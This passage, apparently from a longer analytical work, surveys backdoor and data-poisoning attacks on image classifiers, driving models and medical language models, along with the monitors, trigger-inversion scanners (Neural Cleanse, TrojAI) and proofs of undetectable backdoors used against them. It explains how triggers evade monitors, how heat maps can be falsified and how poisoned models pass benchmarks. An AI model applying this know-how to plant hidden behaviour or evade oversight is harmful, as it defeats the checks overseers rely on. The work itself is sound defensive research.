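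Researchers have since tested physical triggers more thoroughly. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) finds that sunglasses, stickers and Post-it notes can work very well as triggers, but that their success depends on placement, viewpoint and image quality. It also finds that triggers less visible to people often stop working when the image changes, for instance when it is rescaled or taken from a different angle.

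In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this trade-off by drawing a heart on traffic signs in fluorescent ink that is transparent until an ultraviolet lamp turns it red. The attacker has to paint the sign beforehand but can then switch the trigger on and off from a distance, whereas a Post-it note affects every passing car until someone removes it.

The researchers backdoored two object detectors and two vision-language models to ignore a sign, report a stop sign on a blank board, or mistake another sign for a stop sign. They took 104 photographs of signs with the trigger showing, using a phone and a lamp, both five metres from the sign. Across every combination of model, training dataset and goal, the attack succeeded on 94.23 to 100 percent of the photographs. The detectors' accuracy on clean signs fell by an average of only 0.14 percentage points.

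The attack succeeded much less often when the camera was more than 20 metres away, because the sign became too small in the picture. Yuan and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, since a car acts on a sign only when it is near. But a car going 50 kilometres an hour covers 20 metres in about 1.4 seconds. If its camera can recognise signs from further away, it may already have classified the sign correctly several times before the trigger takes effect, and software that compares successive frames could detect the change.

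Digitally pasted triggers don't seem to exaggerate the danger. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares them with physical triggers on real objects, using two collections of traffic-sign images, and finds that physical triggers were typically at least as effective. The paper also measures how often a repaired model gives the correct label despite the trigger. The typical result was similar for both kinds, but results varied more with physical triggers, which the paper attributes to lighting, viewing angle and print quality. A defence that works well on pasted triggers may therefore be less dependable on the road.

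*BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a world model rather than a sign classifier. A world model is a network that predicts how the scene in front of a car will develop. When a rider in yellow appears, the backdoored model predicts a clear road, and the planned path no longer avoids the rider. Its predictions remain good for clips without the trigger, and the paper warns that validation on such clips alone may miss the backdoor. The tests used recorded clips from a front camera and a single open-source system. The paper makes no claim about cars with several kinds of sensor, or about systems that respond to the results of their own driving. Neither this experiment nor the one with fluorescent ink put a backdoored model in control of a moving car.

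### Monitoring a system in use

If testing before deployment misses the backdoor, an operator might hope to catch it later with a monitor that flags suspicious inputs. The difficulty is how rarely the trigger appears. Suppose that a system receives one million inputs a day, of which 10 contain the trigger. The monitor catches 90 percent of these and has a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, so on an average day it raises

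- 0.9 × 10 = 9 true alarms
- 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Only 9 of about 1,009 alarms are real, or 0.9 percent. Catching all 10 triggers would barely change this. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only about 9 harmless inputs in a million, less than a hundredth of the assumed false-alarm rate.

An operator could still have people check every alarm. At five minutes each, 1,009 alarms a day would take 84 hours, the work of about ten full-time staff. A large company could afford that, but people who find nothing wrong in 99 cases out of 100 tend to stop looking carefully. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) calls this alarm fatigue and calls for detectors with few false alarms for that reason. In a car, there may be no time for anyone to check, and braking at every alarm would cause about a hundred needless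 stops for each real attack.

A 90 percent detection rate may also be too optimistic. Yuan and colleagues tested their fluorescent trigger against STRIP, which lays other pictures over an input and checks whether the label stays the same, as it should if a strong trigger is present. STRIP lowered the attack's average success rate by only 2.88 percentage points, partly because the overlaid pictures could cover the heart. At that rate, ten triggered inputs a day would produce one true alarm every three or four days. However, the researchers were testing their own attack, and a defender might adjust STRIP to do better.

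The monitor's alarms are much more reliable if the attacker uses the trigger often. If a million inputs included 10,000 triggered ones instead of 10, the same monitor would raise 9,000 true alarms and about 990 false ones, so about nine in ten alarms would be real. An attacker who leaves a sticker on a sign at a busy junction may produce many triggered inputs without meaning to. Using the trigger rarely makes the backdoor harder to detect, but it usually limits the harm too.

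A second, independent source of information helps even when the trigger is rare. If a second monitor had the same detection and false positive rates as the first but made its errors independently, and the operator acted only when both raised an alarm, there would be about 8 true alarms a day and only 1 false one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest looking for inconsistencies between a car's several cameras, though as a defense against evasion attacks. With a backdoor, the same poisoned model would probably misread the images from both cameras. A stored map of stop signs, or a second model from a different supplier with different training data, would be a better check.

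A single monitor can achieve something similar if its logs record where each alarm occurred. If the 1,000 false alarms fell at random on 100,000 signs, three or more would fall on the same sign on the same day only about once in two months. If all ten triggered inputs came from one sign, nine alarms there would stand out immediately. Real false alarms cluster somewhat, because a bent or dirty sign can confuse the system every time a car passes, but an inspector can check those signs too. An attacker could avoid creating a cluster by using each sign only once.

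The logs should also contain the images, because an inspector who visits a sign in daylight may not see a red heart painted in fluorescent ink that is visible in the recorded frame. An operator who suspects that a mark is the trigger can put it on other signs, photograph them and count the errors. A high count would show what causes the misclassification without anyone interpreting the weights, but it would not show whether somebody planted the trigger.

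## Medical language models trained on false health claims

A language model that has learned false medical claims gives plausible wrong answers to ordinary questions. It doesn't need a trigger like the sticker that made the backdoored road-sign networks fail. Any user may therefore come across a wrong answer, but testers have no trigger to add and remove to see whether it causes the error.

Alber, Yang and colleagues reported the main experiment of this kind in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, January 2025). They replaced some of the text in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, with false medical claims. They then trained language models on the altered collection and compared them with unpoisoned models.

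### Two thousand false articles

TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that the team chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5 percent of the Pile's documents dealt with these topics. The team used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write the misinformation. In the first experiments, they replaced 0.5 or 1 percent of the relevant text in one of the three fields with false articles. The resulting models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects.

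The researchers then lowered the share of false text. In the smallest attack, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.001 percent, with false claims about vaccines. This attack took 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate, and increased harmful content by 4.8 percent, according to the paper's figures as quoted by Tangermann in *Poison the AI Well*. Clinicians judged the harm in the models' passages without knowing which model had written them. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, note that this evaluation goes further than those in most such studies, which only test a model's answers to questions about the altered facts.

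The result for the smallest share is the most quoted, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. In a summary for physicians, Carew gives a P value of 0.038, which means that if the false articles had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about four times in a hundred. He also lists the use of a single training dataset as a significant limitation. The paper estimates that 40,000 articles costing under 100 dollars would have the same effect on Llama 2, a much larger model trained on 2 trillion tokens. This is an extrapolation that assumes 20 times as much text requires 20 times as many articles.

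Alber and colleagues also put the false articles straight into the dataset. A real attacker would have to publish them and wait for a web crawler, the program that collects pages for training. According to NYU Langone, where team member Eric Oermann is a neurosurgeon, an attacker could hide such text in a page's code, where human visitors would not see it. But developers filter the pages they collect, and the filters may remove the text before training begins. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem and introduces HALFLIFE, a method for measuring how much planted text survives.

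### Why the benchmarks missed the harm

The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) that the team used. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs* explains that common benchmarks such as MedQA and PubMedQA test whether a model can retrieve knowledge and reason with it, not how much misinformation it produces. A model can pick the right option in an exam question and still add a false claim when it writes a paragraph of advice.

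Averaging scores across all questions also hides the harm. Suppose that 10 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions concern vaccines, and that poisoning makes a model get three more of them wrong, which lowers its score by 0.3 percentage points. For a model that answers 60 percent correctly, the margin of error on 1,000 questions is about 3 points either way, so the drop would be too small to stand out from chance variation.

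Tian and Rizoiu found a similar pattern on MMLU, a general benchmark of 14,042 questions. They trained one copy of a model further on false statements about capital cities and another on true statements, keeping everything else the same. The poisoned copy scored 4.39 points below the original model but only 0.31 points below the copy trained on true statements, a difference well within what chance could produce. When they altered a fact about the spleen instead, the two gaps were 8.0 and 0.21 points. A tester who compared the poisoned model with the original might blame the false statements for the clear drop, although nearly all of it came from the extra training.

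### What one false answer reveals

A language model's false answer about vaccines may come from planted articles, misinformation posted in good faith, or outdated research. TechSpot notes that even PubMed, a curated database of medical papers, contains outdated research. Language models also invent claims that no training text contained. Sometimes the user supplies the falsehood. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study, published in February 2026, in which nine leading models could repeat false medical claims that the researchers had put into realistic hospital notes or social-media discussions.

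An attacker can also insert false claims by changing a model's weights directly, without using false documents. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1 percent of a model's weights was enough to insert false biomedical facts, while the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. Searching the training data would not reveal such an attack.

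A single wrong answer is weak evidence that a medical model is poisoned. Suppose a sound model answers 5 percent of medical questions wrongly and a poisoned one 5.5 percent. One wrong answer then multiplies the odds that the model is poisoned by 5.5/5, or 1.1, so someone who had put the chance at 1 percent should raise it to 1.1 percent. A tester who tried the right sticker on a road sign would learn far more from one error, because the backdoored networks misread signs with that sticker over 60 times as often as the clean network did.

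Comparing many answers from two models can show that one is worse than the other, but not that anyone made it worse on purpose. To find that out, an investigator has to look at where the training text came from, for instance whether hundreds of similar articles appeared on new websites in the same week.

### How many answers a comparison takes

Let p₁ and p₂ be the two models' true error rates. The number of checked answers needed from each model is approximately

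n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, which means a 5 percent risk of declaring a difference between two equally good models. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of finding the difference if it exists. For error rates of 5 and 5.5 percent:

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0520) / 0.005² ≈ 31,000

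A clinician who spent three minutes on each answer would need about 3,100 hours to check both sets, more than a year and a half of full-time work. The test also needs a clean model for comparison, and a hospital that bought the poisoned model is unlikely to have one.

Larger differences between the error rates take far fewer answers to detect, because the number needed falls with the square of the difference. Distinguishing a 10 percent error rate from a 5 percent one takes only about 430 answers from each model. A tester who suspects vaccine misinformation should therefore ask only about vaccines, where the errors are concentrated. A tester without a specific suspicion could test each of Alber's 60 topics separately with about 26,000 questions per model. About three of those tests would give false alarms by chance, and the tester would have to repeat them. This is still more manageable than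 searching for an unknown trigger, because a medical expert can list the important topics in advance.

The reported 4.8 percent increase could mean 4.8 percentage points or 4.8 percent of the original rate. If the clean model produced harmful content 5 percent of the time, a relative increase would put the poisoned model at 5.24 percent. By the same formula, reliably detecting that difference would take over 130,000 passages from each model, more than clinicians could plausibly have read. Detecting a rise to 9.8 percent would take about 460 from each, so an increase in percentage points seems more likely. TechSpot's figure, that over 7 percent of answers contained incorrect information at the smallest share, is a total rather than an increase, so it does not settle which meaning is correct.

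### Checking the answers against a medical database

TechSpot reports that Alber and colleagues tried and failed to repair the poisoned models with prompt engineering (changing the instructions a model receives) and further training on example answers. Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) adds that giving a model documents to consult did not solve the problem.

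The team then stopped trying to fix the model and instead checked its output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between terms, such as a drug and a disease it treats. A program identifies the medical terms in a model's answer and the relationship stated between them, then looks for that relationship in the graph. If it finds no match, it flags the claim as possible misinformation. In a test on 1,000 passages, the check flagged 91.9 percent of the harmful content. NYU Langone says that the check runs almost in real time on consumer hardware and works with any model.

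This check does not require anyone to read the cause of a false claim off the model, which is impossible according to step 2 of the argument. The program does not use the model's weights, and it can flag a false claim whether it came from an attacker, a careless website or the model itself. People can therefore judge a model's outputs without explaining the model if they have an independent source of truth. Medicine has one for many questions, but courts have no comparable database of correct sentences for checking Herpig's hypothetical sentencing aid.

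At 91.9 percent sensitivity, 81 of every 1,000 harmful passages would still get through. The work the check creates also depends on how many sound passages it flags, especially when harmful ones are rare, as with the road-sign monitor. A program that flags whatever it can't find in the graph will block true findings that are too recent to be there, and it will pass outdated advice if the graph is outdated. An answer can also do harm by leaving out a warning, which the check would miss because there is no false claim to look up.

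Asking another AI system to spot the problem seems a poor substitute. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, a 2026 paper on poisoned research data, AI agents flagged the poisoning in only 6.0 percent of 450 runs, and no combination of agent and prompt exceeded 14 percent. The agents encountered the poisoned data while working, not in training, but they too had to rely on their own judgement to detect it.

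Tian and Rizoiu's experiments suggest that a check should cover everything a model writes, and that testing it on known facts is not enough. They trained models on Facebook posts that claimed police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. These models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other 8. Checking against a knowledge graph is better suited to this problem because it tests relationships, but somebody must first have entered the right ones.

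The capital-city models showed a similar gap between answers and decisions. After training on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", eight models chose the false capital in at least 95.8 percent of direct comparisons. The researchers then used a fixed rule to pick the capital from eight cards, based only on a model's answers to yes-or-no questions about groups of cities. The rule picked the false capital in 2.7 to 21.3 percent of games. Direct questions exaggerated the damage in this case, but they could also hide it. The researchers took a model trained on false statements in place of the true ones and trained it further on the correct capitals. It then chose the right answer in at least 96.4 percent of direct comparisons, but its answers led to the right card in only 10.8 percent of games, which is worse than guessing. A clean model with the same extra training reached 88.4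 percent.

That collapse did not occur when the original training data contained the true statements alongside the false ones, as is more likely on the web. The doses were also much larger than Alber's. The Facebook posts made up 1.76 percent of the training text, about 1,760 times the smallest share in the medical experiment, so these results don't show that a few thousand articles in a huge dataset would have the same effects.

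### Estimated and observed delays

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, estimate that a poisoned medical model would commonly go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months. For a system that allocates donor organs, they estimate 3 to 5 years, because patient numbers are small and outcomes take time to appear. They give good reasons to expect long delays: the errors can look like normal variation between doctors, and privacy law makes hospitals wary of comparing records across patients. But the attacks are hypothetical, and the delays are expert estimates, which Abtahi and colleagues say are not empirical findings. The Alber experiment can't be used to measure the delay, because the researchers knew from the start which models they had poisoned.

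In March 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, began posting online about "bixonimania", a made-up eye condition supposedly caused by blue light. She followed the posts with two fake studies, one of which thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy. Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI* reports that Microsoft's Copilot and other chatbots were describing the disease as real by April. AI Central's *Bixonimania* attributes this to their training data. However, a few weeks is very little time to train and release a new model, and chatbots that search the web could have found the posts directly. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* also cites experts who say that the answers depend partly on what a system retrieves from the internet.

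ChatGPT no longer recognised bixonimania as a standard medical term when the Hindustan Times columnist asked about it in 2026. The answer could have changed at any time in the preceding two years, so this doesn't show when it was corrected. The clearest measured delay involves human readers. The medical journal Cureus published a paper that cited one of the fake studies as genuine, and retracted it nearly two years later, on 30 March 2026, after Nature journalists asked about it.

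## Searching image classifiers for hidden triggers: the TrojAI programme

Checking a language model's output against a database of medical facts can expose a false claim. No such check can expose a hidden trigger until the attacker uses it, so a buyer who wants to know in advance whether an image classifier has a backdoor must examine the model itself. It may be enough to find a small change to the input that makes the network misbehave, even though nobody can read the cause of an output off the weights (step 2 of the argument).

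### Working backwards to the trigger

Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known search of this kind, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. It exploits a side effect of planting a backdoor. Someone normally has to change much of each picture to make a clean network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs, but a small sticker is enough in a backdoored network. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the backdoor as a "shortcut" from the true label to the attacker's.

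The tester needs the network's weights and some clean images, such as the validation set that the user in *BadNets* keeps back, but not the training data or an example of the trigger. For each class t, the method searches for a pattern p and a mask m. The mask assigns each pixel a number between 0, which leaves the pixel as it was, and 1, which replaces it with the pattern. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

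and the search looks for the m and p that minimise

average of L(f(x′; w), t) over the clean images + λ · ‖m‖₁

The first term is small when the network puts the altered images in class t. The second penalises large masks. ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the values in the mask, roughly the number of pixels covered, and λ sets how much size counts. The search moves down the slope of the loss, as training does, but changes the mask and pattern instead of the network's weights. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) re-implements the method with up to 300 steps per class, λ set to 0.02 and a small added penalty for ragged masks.

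The tester now has one mask size per class and looks for one that is abnormally small. *BELT* (2023) gives the rule as

A = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. Unlike a standard deviation, it changes little when one value is extreme. The factor 1.4826 scales MAD to match a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags the model if A is greater than 2.

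Suppose a network has seven classes with mask sizes of 14, 87, 92, 98, 101, 105 and 110 pixels. The median is 98. The distances from it are 84, 11, 6, 0, 3, 7 and 12, and their median is 7. The index for the 14-pixel mask is therefore 84 / (1.4826 × 7), or about 8.1, and the tester would suspect that class. If the attacker had used a trigger that needed 80 pixels instead, the index would be 18 / (1.4826 × 7), or about 1.7, and the tester would miss the backdoor.

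*BELT* and *Towards A Critical Evaluation* both state that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95 percent likely to have a backdoor, but this does not follow from the rule. On a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. If the mask sizes of a clean network with 43 classes were independent and followed such a curve, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one fell that low. Real mask sizes may produce fewer false alarms, but a tester would have to check the threshold on networks known to be clean.

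Clean networks can also have real shortcuts. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse recovered a pattern that pushed nearly all images into a class nobody had poisoned. On a standard collection of small photographs, the pattern it recovered for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane, and a network that responds to a picture of an airplane is working correctly. The search can also stop at a mediocre solution and miss even the small patches it was designed to find.

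The search can also miss a trigger that an attacker designed to work only on stop signs, because it looks for a pattern that works on every image. The tester can search each pair of source and target classes separately, but with 43 classes that takes 1,806 searches instead of 43.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the TrojAI programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor. IARPA says on its website that the goal is software that can "quickly, accurately, and robustly" detect trojans before a model goes into use. In *BadNets*, the same researchers planted the backdoor and examined it, whereas TrojAI gave those two jobs to different people.

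*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how four research teams, led by ARM, ICSI, Peraton and SRI International, built detectors, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led the testing. Over the programme, the testers trained 19,264 models for the test sets, about half of them with backdoors.

In each round, NIST kept some models hidden and published others, labelled as poisoned or clean, for teams to use in developing their detectors. Each team submitted its detector as a sealed program, which NIST ran on the hidden models without an internet connection, so nobody could inspect the models or assist the program. Because a team could submit roughly every 12 hours and adjust its detector after each score, NIST usually held back another set of models to check whether the detector had merely been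 tuned to the test.

The first rounds used artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, with a coloured polygon as the trigger. The testers later made some triggers work only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour, and put up to four triggers in a single model. They also put the polygon on other classes of sign and kept the correct labels, so that the network would learn the combination of polygon and sign class rather than react to the polygon alone. Some triggers were colour filters over the whole picture, which are harder to find by searching for a small patch.

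The hardest part was ensuring that detectors found backdoors and not ordinary faults. A clean network can look backdoored if it often confuses two signs or has a strong adversarial example. The testers therefore trained their models to be accurate and reasonably resistant to adversarial examples. This made the test fairer but probably also easier than real use, because a clean model from a careless publisher may have more accidental weaknesses and cause more false alarms.

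### Results by round

The AUC, the area under a curve that plots detected backdoors against false alarms, eventually became the programme's main score. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows results for trigger inversion (any method that works backwards to a trigger) and related methods.

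| Round | Hidden test models | Best AUC | Other teams' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | not reported |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 | 0.88, 0.71 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 | 0.91, 0.65 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | 0.90, 0.61 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 | not reported |
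| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | not reported |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | not reported |
| Five rounds on language tasks, March 2021 to January 2022 | 360 to 504 each | 0.92 to 0.95 | 0.75 to 0.94 |
| Two rounds on game-playing agents, July and August 2023 | 238 and 296 | 1.00 | not reported |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | not reported |
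| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | not reported |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These figures contradict the strong form of step 2. No team could fully explain how any of these networks reached its outputs, yet the best detectors usually ranked a backdoored model above a clean one. But the choice of detector mattered a great deal. On the same 288 image classifiers in February 2021, SRI's method scored 0.93 and one from Indiana University scored 0.61, not much better than guessing. The results may also overstate how well the approach works, because Reese and colleagues present these 17 rounds as the ones in which trigger inversion succeeded.

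An AUC of 0.91 also leaves many errors. If the detector's scores for clean and backdoored models followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean models would catch only about 60 percent of backdoored ones. The missed backdoors are a more serious weakness than the false alarms, which matter less here than in the road-sign monitor because that system had to judge a million inputs a day. A company that checks 20 clean models a year would needlessly investigate or reject about one of them.

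The search was slow, which limited its use at first. For object detectors, which report several objects in one picture, existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per model, while NIST allowed ten minutes. A Purdue University team developed ODSCAN, which scanned a detector in a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising classes and regions. For image classifiers, the same team cut scanning times by 62 to 99 percent by working mainly on the classes whose masks were small or shrinking fast.

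The teams' other main approach, weight analysis, computes statistics of a model's weights and compares them with those of models already known to be clean or poisoned, without running any images through the model. It was fast and worked best on small models with plenty of known examples, but it worked less well as models grew, because the backdoor became a tiny part of the weights.

Subtracting one set of weights from another can reveal more than the comparison with XZ Utils suggested. When NIST made its backdoored models by retraining one published model, detection became significantly easier, because a detector could examine how each model's weights differed from the original's. Detectors had no such reference when NIST trained every model from its own random starting values. A tester who knows which public model a supplier started from therefore has an advantage.

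### Unfamiliar models and triggers

A detector is most useful if it works on models and triggers that its makers have never seen. NIST warns on its leaderboard that the scores hold for the particular dataset and "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

In the September 2022 round, the best reported AUC for image classifiers fell to 0.86. The models ranged from older convolutional networks to newer vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The teams also had 288 published examples to learn from, instead of about 1,000. Because several things changed at once, the drop can't be attributed to any one of them.

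The two object-detection rounds allow a clearer comparison. The first used two network designs and a single dataset, which favoured detectors trained on the published examples. The second used a variety of designs and datasets. In that round ODSCAN, which searches each model for a trigger, scored 0.926, 21.4 percent above the second-best detector. Searching for the trigger seems to transfer better than learning what earlier backdoored models looked like.

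Across the programme, Reese and colleagues found that many detectors worked well on new network designs and new sources of data, but were extremely sensitive to changes in the learning rate, the number of training passes, the model's accuracy, the kind of trigger and the amount of noise. This is a problem for defenders because the buyer usually knows the network's design, while the attacker chooses the trigger and may control the training settings. Moving to another kind of task was harder still. Image detectors often failed on language tasks, and the teams had to do substantial work to adapt them.

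The testers also tried backdoors that worked less reliably than the ones the detectors had learned to find. For models that answer questions about a text, this lowered the detectors' AUC only slightly, by a median of less than 0.05. For large language models, detectors that had scored perfectly in the main test varied widely, and the worst did no better than guessing. The second test included only 12 backdoored large language models, too few to show how often a detector with a perfect score would do worse on less reliable backdoors.

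Attackers can also adapt to the search by training a network to react only to an exact pattern, so that an approximate reconstruction does not set off the backdoor. In many cases ODSCAN's reconstructed triggers worked only 50 to 70 percent of the time. Clean object detectors had accidental weaknesses that a suitable patch could exploit more than 50 percent of the time. Where these ranges overlap, defenders can't distinguish a backdoor from an accidental weakness by the success rate alone.

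The programme called such accidental weaknesses "natural trojans". A network might learn to associate cows with grass because most of its cow pictures show a field. To reduce the false alarms, the Purdue team compared each reconstructed trigger with the ordinary differences between the two classes. If Alex and Brian differ only in their noses, a pattern that makes the network mistake Alex for Brian by changing his nose is a natural feature rather than a planted one. This check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25 percent. But an attacker could still exploit a natural trojan, so a buyer may be right to reject the model.

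The closing report concludes that reducing the threat is "feasible, but not simple". It advises organisations to combine scanning with checks on where data and models came from, filters on inputs and monitoring during use. It also calls complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem.

### Reconstructed triggers and heat maps

Trigger inversion produces a pattern that a tester can try on new photographs, but the pattern can be hard to recognise. TrojAI researchers entered a 2024 competition in which organisers had planted known and secret triggers in an image classifier. Their method reconstructed each trigger and used an image generator to make the reconstruction look more natural. A hundred people then tried to identify the result from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5 percent of the time.

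People recognised a clownfish patch 92 percent of the time and a smiling face patch 82 percent, but a strawberry patch only 17 percent. They recognised an elephant-skin texture applied to the whole picture 5 percent of the time, although that trigger had worked on the network every time. This entry had the second-highest average recognition rate in the competition. An investigator may therefore be able to show that a backdoor exists without learning what the attacker's trigger actually looks like.

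Heat maps seem to offer a simpler explanation. A heat map colours each pixel of an image according to how much it influenced the network's output. One way to compute that influence is to multiply the pixel's value by the slope of the loss with respect to that pixel. If the network classifies a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign, and the square lights up on the map, an analyst has good reason to suspect that the square is a trigger.

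But this requires a picture that already contains the trigger. On ordinary photographs the backdoor is inactive, and the map may look normal. The map would also highlight a sticker that worked as an adversarial example on a clean network, so a highlighted sticker does not prove that the network was poisoned.

An attacker who controls the training can also falsify the heat map. Noppel and colleagues, in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), confirmed that heat maps tend to highlight the trigger of a conventional backdoor. They then built backdoored networks in which the trigger let an attacker control both the prediction and the heat map. In one version, the network gave the attacker's label while the heat map stayed as it would have been without the trigger. In another, which *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) calls a red herring,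 the heat map drew attention away from the attack. A normal-looking heat map is therefore weak evidence that a network from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor.

The same calculations are more useful when a detector compares them across many models. SRI measured how strongly game-playing agents reacted to each part of a scene. Clean agents had learned to avoid squares of lava, and this produced negative values that the backdoored agents lacked. A classifier trained on known clean and backdoored agents reached an AUC of 0.99, and 0.98 on new game environments without adjustment. The method doesn't require anyone to judge pictures by eye, but it does need a collection of known clean and backdoored models. Noppel's result also raises the possibility that an attacker could train a model to imitate the clean ones.

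### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

TrojAI's detectors missed some backdoors, but a better detector might have caught them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no practical detector can exist for certain backdoors if some widely used cryptographic assumptions hold.

In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The bank can test the model as much as it likes, but it doesn't have the key.

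Formally, an honest procedure called Train produces a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. The attacker's procedure, Backdoor, produces a classifier h̃ and a key. A third procedure, Activate, uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A satisfies

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

The test A outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. It is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the difficulty of the underlying cryptographic problem. The term negl(n) is a quantity that becomes smaller than 1 divided by any fixed power of n once n is large enough. In other words, the test flags backdoored models practically no more often than clean ones.

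The strength of the guarantee depends on what the tester may look at. In the *black-box* version, the tester can only submit inputs and see the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add such a backdoor to any model, assuming that nobody can forge digital signatures. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. As with the XZ backdoor, which also relies on a secret key, seeing the attacker use the backdoor doesn't enable anyone else to use it. But the black-box guarantee doesn't cover testers who can inspect the weights, as is done in Neural Cleanse.

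The *white-box* version hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the complete model, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on clean data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of model. The first, called Random Fourier Features, passes the input through many randomly chosen wave functions and learns how to weight the results. The second is a neural network with a single hidden layer of random units. The proof for the first assumes that certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions are hard to solve. The proof for the second assumes that it is hard to find a hidden, fully connected group in a large random network of points.

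Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors are impossible to detect, though they summarise the result more broadly as "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Their white-box proofs do not cover the deep networks in *BadNets* or TrojAI, and they leave open whether other popular training methods allow the same technique. The proofs also do not cover an attacker who can only add bad examples to a dataset. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoning the data would probably leave detectable traces.

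The theorem means that a scan that finds nothing can't certify a model from an untrusted supplier as clean, although a tester can demonstrate that any trigger it does find is real. Goldwasser and colleagues instead consider defences that include supervising the training, with random numbers supplied by someone the attacker doesn't control, and treating the finished model or its inputs without first detecting anything.

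A later result further narrows the danger from poisoned data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels of training examples. The attacker labels the examples using a rule V that decides whether an input counts as a trigger. If training on them produces a model that reacts only to triggers, the training procedure has learned V, and a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn in this way.

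Kaneko tested this on four language models with secret trigger rules. When the rule was easy, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When it was hard, both stayed at chance. The result doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker tampers with the random numbers instead of the labels. It also applies to reconstructing the rule, not to discovering that a backdoor exists, and the defender must already have representative examples of triggered inputs. A buyer testing a new classifier has no such examples, but an operator might collect some after an attack if the system logged the images.

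## Language models poisoned in pretraining and then trained on clean data

A developer who cannot find a backdoor may still try to remove it by training the model further on clean data. Language model developers do something similar with every model, since they usually choose and check the post-training data themselves. If post-training reliably removed the effects of poisoning, poisoned web pages would matter much less.

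Lohn reported a backdoor that survived retraining on new data. Later experiments have produced more such backdoors, but also some that clean training almost eliminated. Whether a backdoor survives seems to depend largely on how strongly the attacker planted the behaviour and on whether the clean examples resemble it.

### Why clean examples can leave a backdoor alone

Suppose a bank uses a logistic model to decide on loans. The model computes the probability of approval as

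p = σ(w·x + v·t), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

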